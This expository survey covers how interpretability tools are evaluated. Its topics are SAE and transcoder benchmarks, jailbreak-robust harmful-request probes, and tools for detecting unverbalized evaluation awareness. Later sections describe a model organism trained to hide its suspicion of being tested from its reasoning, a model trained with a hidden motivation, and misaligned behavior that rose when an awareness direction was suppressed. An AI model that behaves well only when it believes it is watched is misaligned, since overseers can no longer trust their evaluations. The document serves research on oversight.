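A benchmark that compares SAEs only with each other can't show whether an SAE is worth using. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compares SAEs with simpler methods at detecting a concept in a passage and at steering a model to write about it. For each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, it uses 500 concepts taken from automatic descriptions of SAE features. For steering, a language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, based on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The score is their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any rating is 0.

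| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

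SAEs were much worse than the mean difference at detecting concepts, but most of the gap came from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Even that is hard to call a success, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

Methods that were better at detection weren't consistently better at steering. The features chosen with labels steered slightly worse than those chosen by description, and the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than both sets of features. Across the eight methods that used the model's activations for both tasks, the rank correlation between detection and steering scores was only 0.29. This fits the earlier evidence that the best direction for detecting a property often isn't the best one for changing it.

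Prompting beat every other steering method. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) had reported a similar result and found that edits based on SAEs, probes and the logit lens often made the text less coherent.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They expected a probe that reads only a few SAE features to work better on new kinds of prompt than an ordinary linear probe, because it seemed less likely to learn accidental patterns. They trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks.

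The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 could, and they worked on similar prompts but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, and it did significantly worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. This suggests that the part of the activations the SAE failed to reconstruct contained information about harmful intent. The SAE did help them notice accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets. They removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probe. After this and similar work elsewhere, the team gave SAE research a lower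 priority, though it kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behavior.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 datasets. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In a post about the results, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

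Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that SAEs had done badly on AxBench because their features had poor labels. They relabeled features in Gemma-2-9B by matching them with user tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the forums they used, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, but below prompting.

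This is good evidence that some SAE features steer well and that AxBench underrated them. It doesn't show that an SAE can match LoRA on any concept a user might ask for, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which they had found a good feature. They also took the LoRA score from the original study, which used different concepts. Prompting improved with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too.

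### Auditing the benchmarks

Researchers who choose between SAEs by benchmark score need to know whether better SAEs reliably score higher. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) set five criteria for a good metric.

1. The score rises with the SAE's true quality, wherever that quality is known.
2. The score improves as the SAE trains.
3. The score barely changes when the evaluation runs again on the same SAE with a different random seed.
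4. Differences between SAEs are larger than the metric's own fluctuations.
5. The ranking of SAEs stays the same under settings that should be interchangeable.

The audit covered SAEBench's versions of sparse probing, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability and RAVEL. It also covered sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

For the reseeding test, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The SAE doesn't change between runs, so any difference in scores is noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each have to differ by about 3.93s before the gap is reliable at the 95 percent level. This factor is √2 times 2.78, where √2 accounts for the noise in both scores and 2.78 is the 95 percent multiplier when s is estimated from only five runs.

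| Metric | Average score | s | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable gap is nearly as large as the score itself.

A repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing, so the audit also used SAEs of known quality. Chanin used a synthetic model whose activations are sums of 16,384 known feature directions. Some features form hierarchies in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as a phishing feature might be active only when a harmful-request feature is. The test covered 35 SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 features. One measure of true quality is the average cosine similarity between SAE features and true directions, with each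 feature matched to a different direction.

Sparse probing tracked this measure fairly well. For combinations of features that the SAEs were large enough to learn, the rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on how many features the probe could read. The correlation was −0.03 for TPP with 10 features ablated. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 features ablated but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score lower with 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs even at the more favorable setting of 10 ablated features.

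The next test followed four SAEs for Gemma-2-2B through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 50 or more features ablated, TPP and SCR both fell for all four SAEs as training went on. With 10 ablated, TPP rose for all four, but SCR fell for two.

Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a clear warning sign about the metric. This assumes that training makes an SAE better, but training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, and both can improve while absorption makes concepts harder to isolate. A score that detects absorption might therefore be correct to fall. The case against SCR and TPP is stronger because they also did badly on the synthetic model, where the SAEs' quality was known.

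The hardest test was to distinguish SAEs that differ only slightly, as developers usually need to do. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each and calculated how much of each metric's variation came from the choice of variant. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants reliably. Four came from SAEBench's basic checks: reconstruction error, two closely related measures, and the share of features that are ever active. The others were two settings of sae-probes and one of the RAVEL scores. Next-token loss and KL divergence, which are closer to behavior than reconstruction error is, gave only weak evidence of a difference.

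Among the benchmarks that go beyond reconstruction, sae-probes performed best overall, but it tests only the encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE, giving each feature another feature's direction, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, while TPP and SCR correctly fell to about zero. An SAE with random weights still scored 0.745 on sae-probes, so 0.745 is a better reference point than 0.5. Steering uses the decoder's directions, so a researcher who plans to steer with an SAE's features needs a test that involves the decoder.

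The synthetic results may not carry over to real models. The synthetic activations are sums of fixed directions by construction, and a real model may represent some concepts in other ways. SCR's correlation with true quality also varied with the details of the synthetic model, ranging from −0.10 to 0.90 across three modified versions, though each version had only five trained SAEs. The synthetic model can show whether a metric tracks the recovery of features, but it doesn't write text, so it can't show whether an SAE that recovers more features is better at predicting or changing what a language model does.

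### Matching the output through a different mechanism

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain. A transcoder is a similar model that predicts a layer's output from its input, so it substitutes for the layer's computation. Researchers use transcoders to trace how features in one layer affect features in later layers.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, explains how a transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately but compute it in a different way. In the note, the "model" takes the absolute value of each number in a list, which needs two units per number:

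|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

Most of the numbers in the training data were zero, and the rest were random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the model's own units. Olah then changed the data so that 5 percent of it was a single repeated list, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that detected this list and produced the whole answer, although the model has no such feature. The transcoder memorized the list because doing so required one active feature instead of three.

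A simplified version with three non-negative inputs shows what can go wrong. Suppose one transcoder feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to all three outputs. Each output also has its own feature, which adds ReLU of the matching input minus the other two.

| Input | Model's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
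| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If nearly all the training data looks like the first two rows, the transcoder has almost no reconstruction error and a lower L0 than the true mechanism. Held-out data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference, but the last two rows do.

For refusal, the equivalent of the repeated list could be a well-known jailbreak that appears many times in the transcoder's training text. The transcoder might learn a feature for that exact prompt, even if the model refuses it through a general check for harmful requests. A researcher who relied on the transcoder might wrongly predict that the model would comply with a reworded version. A circuit's faithfulness score might not reveal this error either, since it also comes from comparing outputs on a given set of prompts.

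Olah suggests comparing Jacobians as well as outputs. A layer's Jacobian lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At (1, 1, 1), raising the first input changes only the model's first output but all three of the transcoder's. Penalizing such differences during training removed the memorized feature in the toy model. Olah stresses that the note is preliminary, and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where each neuron helps represent several features.

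*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) made this comparison in a real model, Gemma 3 4B. In the later layers, the only transcoder features that closely matched the MLP's Jacobian were near copies of individual MLP neurons. Keeping only the most active neurons matched the Jacobian at least as well as the whole transcoder did.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that transcoders had lower reconstruction error than a substitute that kept only the most active neurons and applied a trained linear correction to their combined output. But the corrected neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. The researchers infer that some of what transcoders capture has no bearing on the model's behavior. This inference is uncertain because they trained the correction partly to reduce KL, which gives the neurons an advantage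 on that measure. Without the correction, the neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures.

Learned features can also differ greatly from the true ones even when reconstruction error is low. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a transcoder and an SAE on a model with known features. The transcoder had the lower normalized error (0.01 against 0.038) and its features were closer to the true ones, so in this case ranking the two by reconstruction error gave the correct order. But the transcoder's average cosine similarity with the true output directions was only 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees.

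Small errors can add up when researchers replace many layers at once. Barez and colleagues describe cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer. When these replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. To analyze a particular prompt, researchers usually keep the original attention patterns and add back the transcoder's error at each layer. The substitute then reproduces the original activations exactly, however poor the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence that its features are right.

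## Testing tools where no behavior reveals the answer

A researcher can check a refusal metric by reading the model's responses. That doesn't work for a claim about something the model never expresses, such as "the model suspected a test but didn't mention it", because a model that suspects a test can write the same refusal as one that doesn't.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, explain why the obvious workarounds fail. Asking the model afterwards whether it noticed a test changes the input, so the question may raise the suspicion. Labeling prompts by their source shows which are tests, but not which the model took for tests. Counting how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it suspects one.

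They cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's model Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11.0 percent. The newer model therefore seems less suspicious when judged by its spontaneous mentions but more suspicious when judged by its answers.

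Researchers therefore rely on substitutes for the missing answer. They can train a model to have a hidden property they know about, ask similar questions whose answers they can check, or look for agreement between independent methods.

### A model that marks its own suspicions

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a particular trait so that they can study it. Donnelly and colleagues wanted one that would leave its suspicions out of its reasoning but reveal them in its answers, so they trained Qwen3.5-27B in two stages.

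1. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models, the X100 series, which add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation.
2. The model then used the symbol, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. Donnelly and colleagues had another model edit these passages out, then trained the organism to prefer the edited versions.

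Mentions of a test in the organism's reasoning fell close to zero on most benchmarks but stayed as high as 20 percent on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues then used § as the label for whether the organism had recognized a prompt as a test. To check the label, they told the organism that it was an X100 model, and in some runs they added that the conversation was or wasn't an evaluation. The table gives percentages of responses.

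| Prompts | Original model mentions a test question | Original model mentions an intent to test it | §, no further information | §, told it is an evaluation | §, told it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 34.5 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 44.5 | 1.5 | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 7.5 | 9.5 | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 |

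The symbol clearly responds to statements about evaluation, but without one it mostly tracks whether the prompt is formatted like an exam question. Across 3,176 prompts, its rank correlation with the original model's remarks was 0.42 for remarks about test questions and −0.09 for remarks about an intent to test the model. The label therefore largely misses the suspicion that matters most for safety, which is that somebody is checking whether the model will misbehave. On two tool-use benchmarks, the symbol appeared in at most 6.3 percent of responses even when the organism was aware that it was being evaluated.

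So the label is itself a proxy, but it is still useful because it varies from prompt to prompt and a tool can try to predict it. Donnelly and colleagues built three kinds of tool on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what § meant. They then applied the tools to the organism's activations from before it wrote the symbol.

- They used ten linear probes. Four came from contrasting evaluation and deployment prompts, and six from reasoning in which the original model did or didn't mention a test.
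- The Jacobian lens translates an activation into words, like the logit lens, but uses an average linear approximation of the layers still to come. They computed 22 scores from the probabilities it gave to words about evaluation and deployment.
- An activation oracle is a copy of the model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation. They asked it whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment.

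The tools generally worked best just before the organism began its reasoning. The table gives AUROCs at that position for the best tool of each kind and for one of the contrast probes. EvalAwareBench and Triggers are two prompt sets for studying evaluation awareness.

| Prompts | Best probe | Contrast probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
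| BBH | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The BBH scores mean little because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, better than any of these tools. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.53 for the best probe, 0.66 for the lens and 0.56 for the oracle. Even these medians are somewhat inflated, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best version of each tool by its results on the same benchmarks. With the oracle's fine-tuning switched off, the best of its 18 readouts still had a median of 0.580 over all four benchmarks.

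The contrast probe was no better than guessing on WildChat, yet its direction was the most effective for steering. Steering toward evaluation raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 percent, and steering the other way lowered the rate on WildChat from 14.8 to 0.9 percent. As with the truth directions, a direction can work well for steering but poorly for detection.

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current tools don't reliably detect unspoken evaluation awareness, even in a setting they consider easy. The scores support this, but it is less clear why the tools scored poorly. The tools looked for signs of evaluation in general, while the symbol mostly tracked exam-question formatting. Training may also have changed the activations that the tools were built to read. A probe trained on the symbol itself would show whether the activations contain the information at all.

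### How a test model's training affects the results

Donnelly and colleagues built only one organism, which they list as a limitation. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, show how much this limitation can matter. They trained 61 organisms from two base models with about a billion parameters each, using seven training methods. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts.

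The model organisms were matched on how often they showed their quirk when it was relevant. For each quirk, nearly all had rates within 6 percentage points of a reference organism's. A researcher who looked only at this rate would have considered them interchangeable.

The interpretability results still varied widely, and the training method that made one quirk easiest to find often didn't do the same for another. Quirks tended to be hard to find when Szablewski and colleagues had worked them into the model's original preference training data instead of adding them afterwards. They were also hard to find in "students", which learned a quirk only by imitating the responses of an organism built on a different base model. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained organisms but only 16.3 percent in students.

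The strongest results generally came from comparing the organism's activations with those of the model it was trained from, but a real model with an unknown flaw may have no clean version to compare against. The experiments used small models and harmless quirks, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. Still, the experiments are good evidence that two organisms can behave the same way and differ in how hard they are to interpret.

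In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) suggest that some of the variation comes from damage during training. Two of the cake organisms showed their quirk at the same rate, about 71 percent, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

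The relationship doesn't always run in that direction. Wang and colleagues also trained model organisms with demographic biases in medical reasoning. For racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (correlation 0.49), but for gender bias, it revealed less in models that had kept more of their chat quality (correlation −0.40). Because these are correlations, the damage to the models' abilities may not be what changes the results, and there is no simple way to correct a tool's score for it.

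One of their recommendations is to average the organism's weights with the original model's:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_organism.

In one model organism with an age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers essentially unchanged, while lower values eventually weakened the bias. Moving toward the original weights also restored most of the lost medical accuracy. This makes the organism a more realistic test, though the bias may still be stored differently from a naturally acquired one.

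### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a method for turning an activation into readable text. The method uses three copies of a language model. Anthropic has tested it on both a model organism and the company's ordinary models.

1. The target model supplies an activation.
2. The verbalizer receives the activation and writes a description of it.
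3. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training rewards the verbalizer and reconstructor for making the rebuilt activation similar to the original. The training score therefore measures reconstruction, as with an SAE, but researchers use the tool for its descriptions.

A false description can still produce an accurate reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the user is testing me" whenever a prompt has an unusual layout, and the reconstructor learns to turn that phrase into the activation for an unusual layout. The reconstruction would be accurate, but the text would mislead a researcher. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that descriptions became more informative during training. That supports reconstruction as a training goal but doesn't show that any particular description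 is true.

Anthropic warns that the descriptions can include made-up details. One claimed that the prompt contained phrases like "Wearing my white jacket" when it didn't. Readers can catch this kind of error by checking the prompt, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for themes across descriptions instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm findings with independent methods.

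Its results on evaluation awareness show why confirmation is needed. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16 percent of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test. They showed such signs on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of real conversations.

The gap suggests that the descriptions reflect some difference between tests and ordinary use. That difference might be suspicion, but benchmark problems also differ from ordinary conversations in subject and format, much as the two kinds of BBH prompt differed in their first word. A comparison with similar real coding tasks would be more convincing.

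The strongest evidence for natural language autoencoders comes from an auditing game. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor had to find the motivation without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the autoencoders and less than 3 percent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The tool helped, but the auditor still failed at least 85 percent of the time, and the result comes from a single model organism.

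### Predicting what an edited prompt will do

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tests whether tools help predict which features of a prompt cause behaviors that nobody deliberately trained into a model. A researcher can check such a prediction by editing the prompt and sampling new responses.

In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. When the parameters were named "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names "max" and "min" evidently misled it.

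Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation.

1. They sampled 30 responses to each prompt, mostly from real user conversations.
2. A language model looked for unexpected behavior.
3. An agent tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, sampled 30 new responses for each, and measured how often the behavior occurred.
4. A judge checked whether the experiments supported the agent's explanation.

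They used only the measured rates as ground truth, because the written explanations could be wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points, labeled it false if the change was at most 15, and excluded the rest. With 30 responses each for the original and edited versions, the standard error of the difference is at most 13 points, so the gap between the thresholds should prevent most mislabeling from sampling error.

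A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received the original conversation and the proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the statement was true. In some conditions, it could also call an interpretability tool up to five times. The tools could only read activations, because changing them could come close to running the experiment itself. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors. The table gives AUROCs on 1,294 statements about Gemma-3-27B.

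| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B as the target model either. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and the amount of text each call returned, and had another model try to improve the instructions overnight, but none of these changes helped.

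The tools' output did affect the predictions. In one case, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma used "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different function. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers, which suggested that Gemma had chosen a well-known name. After reading them, the predictor lowered its estimated probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing it eliminated the behavior.

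A language model judge found that the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 3 of 479 true cases (0.6 percent). Weaker hints appeared in 47 percent of true cases and 30 percent of false ones. Adding these hints to the predictions based on the conversation alone raised AUROC by only 0.001, so they evidently contained little that a careful reader couldn't get from the conversation.

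These results seem to conflict with the success of such tools in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a trained-in quirk often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever is out of place. The cause of ordinary behavior is usually already in the prompt, so the predictor has to work out which of many visible features matters, and a list of concepts doesn't show which one does.

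The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change the models' own behavior. Trained versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 on new cases. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of the two, that model predicted its own behavior no better than the other model did. The improvement from training therefore doesn't show that a model can report on its own internal states.

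### What the counterfactual test stands in for

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is a proxy. Anyone who can sample from the model can run the edited prompt, so predicting the result isn't useful in itself. They argue that a proxy is largely unavoidable, because researchers most need interpretability tools where no other method can check the answer. The best available test is then the same kind of question, such as why a model did something unusual, but with an answer researchers can measure. How well the results apply to the harder questions depends on how similar the causes are.

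In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss its implications for the reports that Anthropic publishes with new models. They write that the behaviors in those reports tend to be more sophisticated than a coding mistake and might have clearer internal representations. The claims in the reports are also often about what a model believed rather than what caused its behavior.

But a claim about belief often implies one about causes. For example, the claim that a model saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them without that belief. A tool might also correctly detect that a model suspects it is being tested without showing that the suspicion made the model refuse. Donnelly and colleagues tested detection, while this study tested whether tools help identify causes. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims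 based on these tools as only suggestive, which seems right because the tools added nothing where the answers were known.

Defenders of these tools often say they are better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped researchers explain a behavior, including one where Claude answered English questions in Russian because of faulty training data. They described each behavior, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, both models included the right one among their first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, these cases are weak evidence that the tool finds explanations people or models would otherwise miss.

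### When independent methods agree

If two tools both indicate that a model suspects a test, the claim becomes more credible, but how much more depends on whether the tools make the same mistakes. Suppose a model suspects a test on 20 percent of prompts, and each tool flags 60 percent of those prompts and 20 percent of the others. A flag from one tool triples the odds, which raises the probability from 20 to 43 percent. If the tools' errors are independent, a second flag raises it to 69 percent. If both tools are responding to the same phrase in the prompt, the second flag leaves the probability at 43 percent.

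For example, all four tools in Donnelly and colleagues' results table scored above 0.7 on BBH, but they all read activations from the same prompts, whose first word nearly gave away the label. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it might look. A prompt edit or a steering experiment would add more evidence than another tool that reads the same activations, because its errors would likely have different causes.

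### The dispute over proxy tasks

Researchers disagree about how much success on a substitute test shows. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, argues that interpretability researchers should measure progress by performance on "proxy tasks". A proxy task may measure behavior directly, but it stands in for a goal that researchers can't test yet, usually one involving future models. The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would make researchers more confident that they were getting closer to the goal.

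The argument draws on the team's experience. The team spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. It learned more from practical tasks, such as Smith and colleagues' comparison of probes for harmful requests.

Its main example is evaluation awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests, but it was much better at recognizing them. When Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. Google DeepMind treats this as one of the best available proxies for suppressing evaluation awareness in future models.

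Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reply in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would produce success there but fail on the real goal. They call this a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence can distinguish the proposed explanation from its rivals. On their account, SAE probes fail on new kinds of data because the training data did not determine which features should generalize.

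The two positions are closer than they first appear. Google DeepMind warns that researchers can optimize a proxy task without solving the underlying problem, for example by building a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It advises researchers to look for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal and to test on different data. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the assumptions under which success should carry over, so that they can predict failures.

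Their requirement is hard to meet in full because nobody can list every possible explanation of a result, but researchers can test specific alternative explanations. The contrast probe's AUROC of 0.931 on BBH could mean that it detects evaluation awareness or how the prompt begins. Its score of 0.477 on WildChat supports the second explanation. Similarly, a tool that finds a quirk in one model organism may be detecting traces of the training method. Testing the tool on student models that learned the same quirk by imitation would help to check this.

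Negative results need the same treatment. The tools in Karvonen and colleagues' study might have failed because the predictor used them badly. The repeated tests with other predictors and settings make that less likely, but a better tool might still be able to extract the causes from the same activations.

One explanation for Sonnet 4.5's rise to 8 percent is that the model had been behaving well because it recognized the tests. Another is that subtracting the direction impaired its judgment. Google DeepMind calls distinguishing these explanations a core difficulty of such work. If subtracting unrelated directions of the same size raised the rate just as much, the result would provide little evidence about evaluation awareness.

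## Matching the wording of a claim to its measurement

A researcher who can't run a stronger test can still make an accurate claim by wording it to match what the experiment measured.

### One result at four strengths

Suppose a researcher ablates one attention head, H, while a model reads 100 harmful requests. On average, the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" falls from 4 to 2. The researcher could describe this result in four ways, each stronger than the one before.

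| What the claim is about | Wording | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The score | "Ablating H halved the average logit difference between 'Sorry' and 'Sure' on 100 harmful requests" | None, if the paper also says what replaced H's output |
| The chosen answer | "Ablating H changes the first token the model writes" | The token the model picks from its full vocabulary, with and without H, under a stated decoding rule |
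| Free responses | "Ablating H makes the model refuse less often" | Graded responses, with and without H |
| The mechanism | "H is how the model decides to refuse" | Tests of sufficiency, specificity and other routes, and evidence of what information H carries |

The claim about the score doesn't imply that H is special. To show that it is, the researcher would have to ablate other heads for comparison. If H stood out in a search over hundreds of heads, its measured effect is probably somewhat exaggerated, so the researcher should measure it again on new requests.

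The average drop in the logit difference between "Sorry" and "Sure" doesn't show how many answers changed. Suppose "Sorry" starts 4 ahead on each of 100 requests and no other token is in contention. If the difference falls by 2 on all 100, "Sorry" stays ahead and greedy decoding gives the same first token every time. If it falls by 5 on 40 requests and doesn't change on the other 60, the average drop is also 2, but the model now opens with "Sure" on 40 requests.

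A claim about refusals needs full responses, or a score that researchers have calibrated against labeled responses from both the original and the ablated model. It also needs enough responses to estimate the change precisely. If ablation stops refusals on 15 of 100 requests and causes them on 5 others, the refusal rate falls by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.4. Researchers should count garbled responses separately, because a model that writes nonsense has neither refused nor complied.

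Claims about mechanism are the hardest to support. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes an attention head that passed several tests, but the results still didn't support the strongest claim. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to add and subtract clock times. Ablating a set of five heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Probes could decode task information from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's normal activations at the prompt's tokens reversed 82 percent of the damage from ablation.

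If that head carried an instruction to add, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The patch raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, but a patch from a prompt that also called for subtraction raised it more, by 1.338 nats. The head evidently carried broad information about the prompt rather than a specific instruction to add.

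This evidence supports "the model needs this head for time arithmetic" but not "this head selects addition". A head that selects the operation could still exist. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. When Quirke checked the method on three small models trained for the purpose, only one had a transferable state. A head could also be part of the mechanism without carrying an instruction that works in another prompt.

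### Gaps between claims and evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Its rungs are association (A predicts B), intervention (changing A changes B) and counterfactuals (on this input, B would have been different if A had been different). They then list seven common gaps between what a paper implies and what its evidence supports. The examples below apply three of them to refusal.

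| Gap | Implied claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| From existence to uniqueness | "This is the refusal circuit" | This circuit reproduces the refusals, but others might too |
| From a subspace to a direction | "The model represents harmfulness along this direction" | This direction predicts harmfulness best in one dataset |
| From sufficiency to necessity | "The model can't refuse without this head" | Patching this head can produce a refusal |

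Suppose a model represents violence along one dimension and fraud along another. A probe trained on violent requests will find the violence dimension, and one trained on scams will find the fraud dimension. Both may be accurate on their own data, but neither has found "the harmfulness direction". Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting a feature's label together with the dataset it came from.

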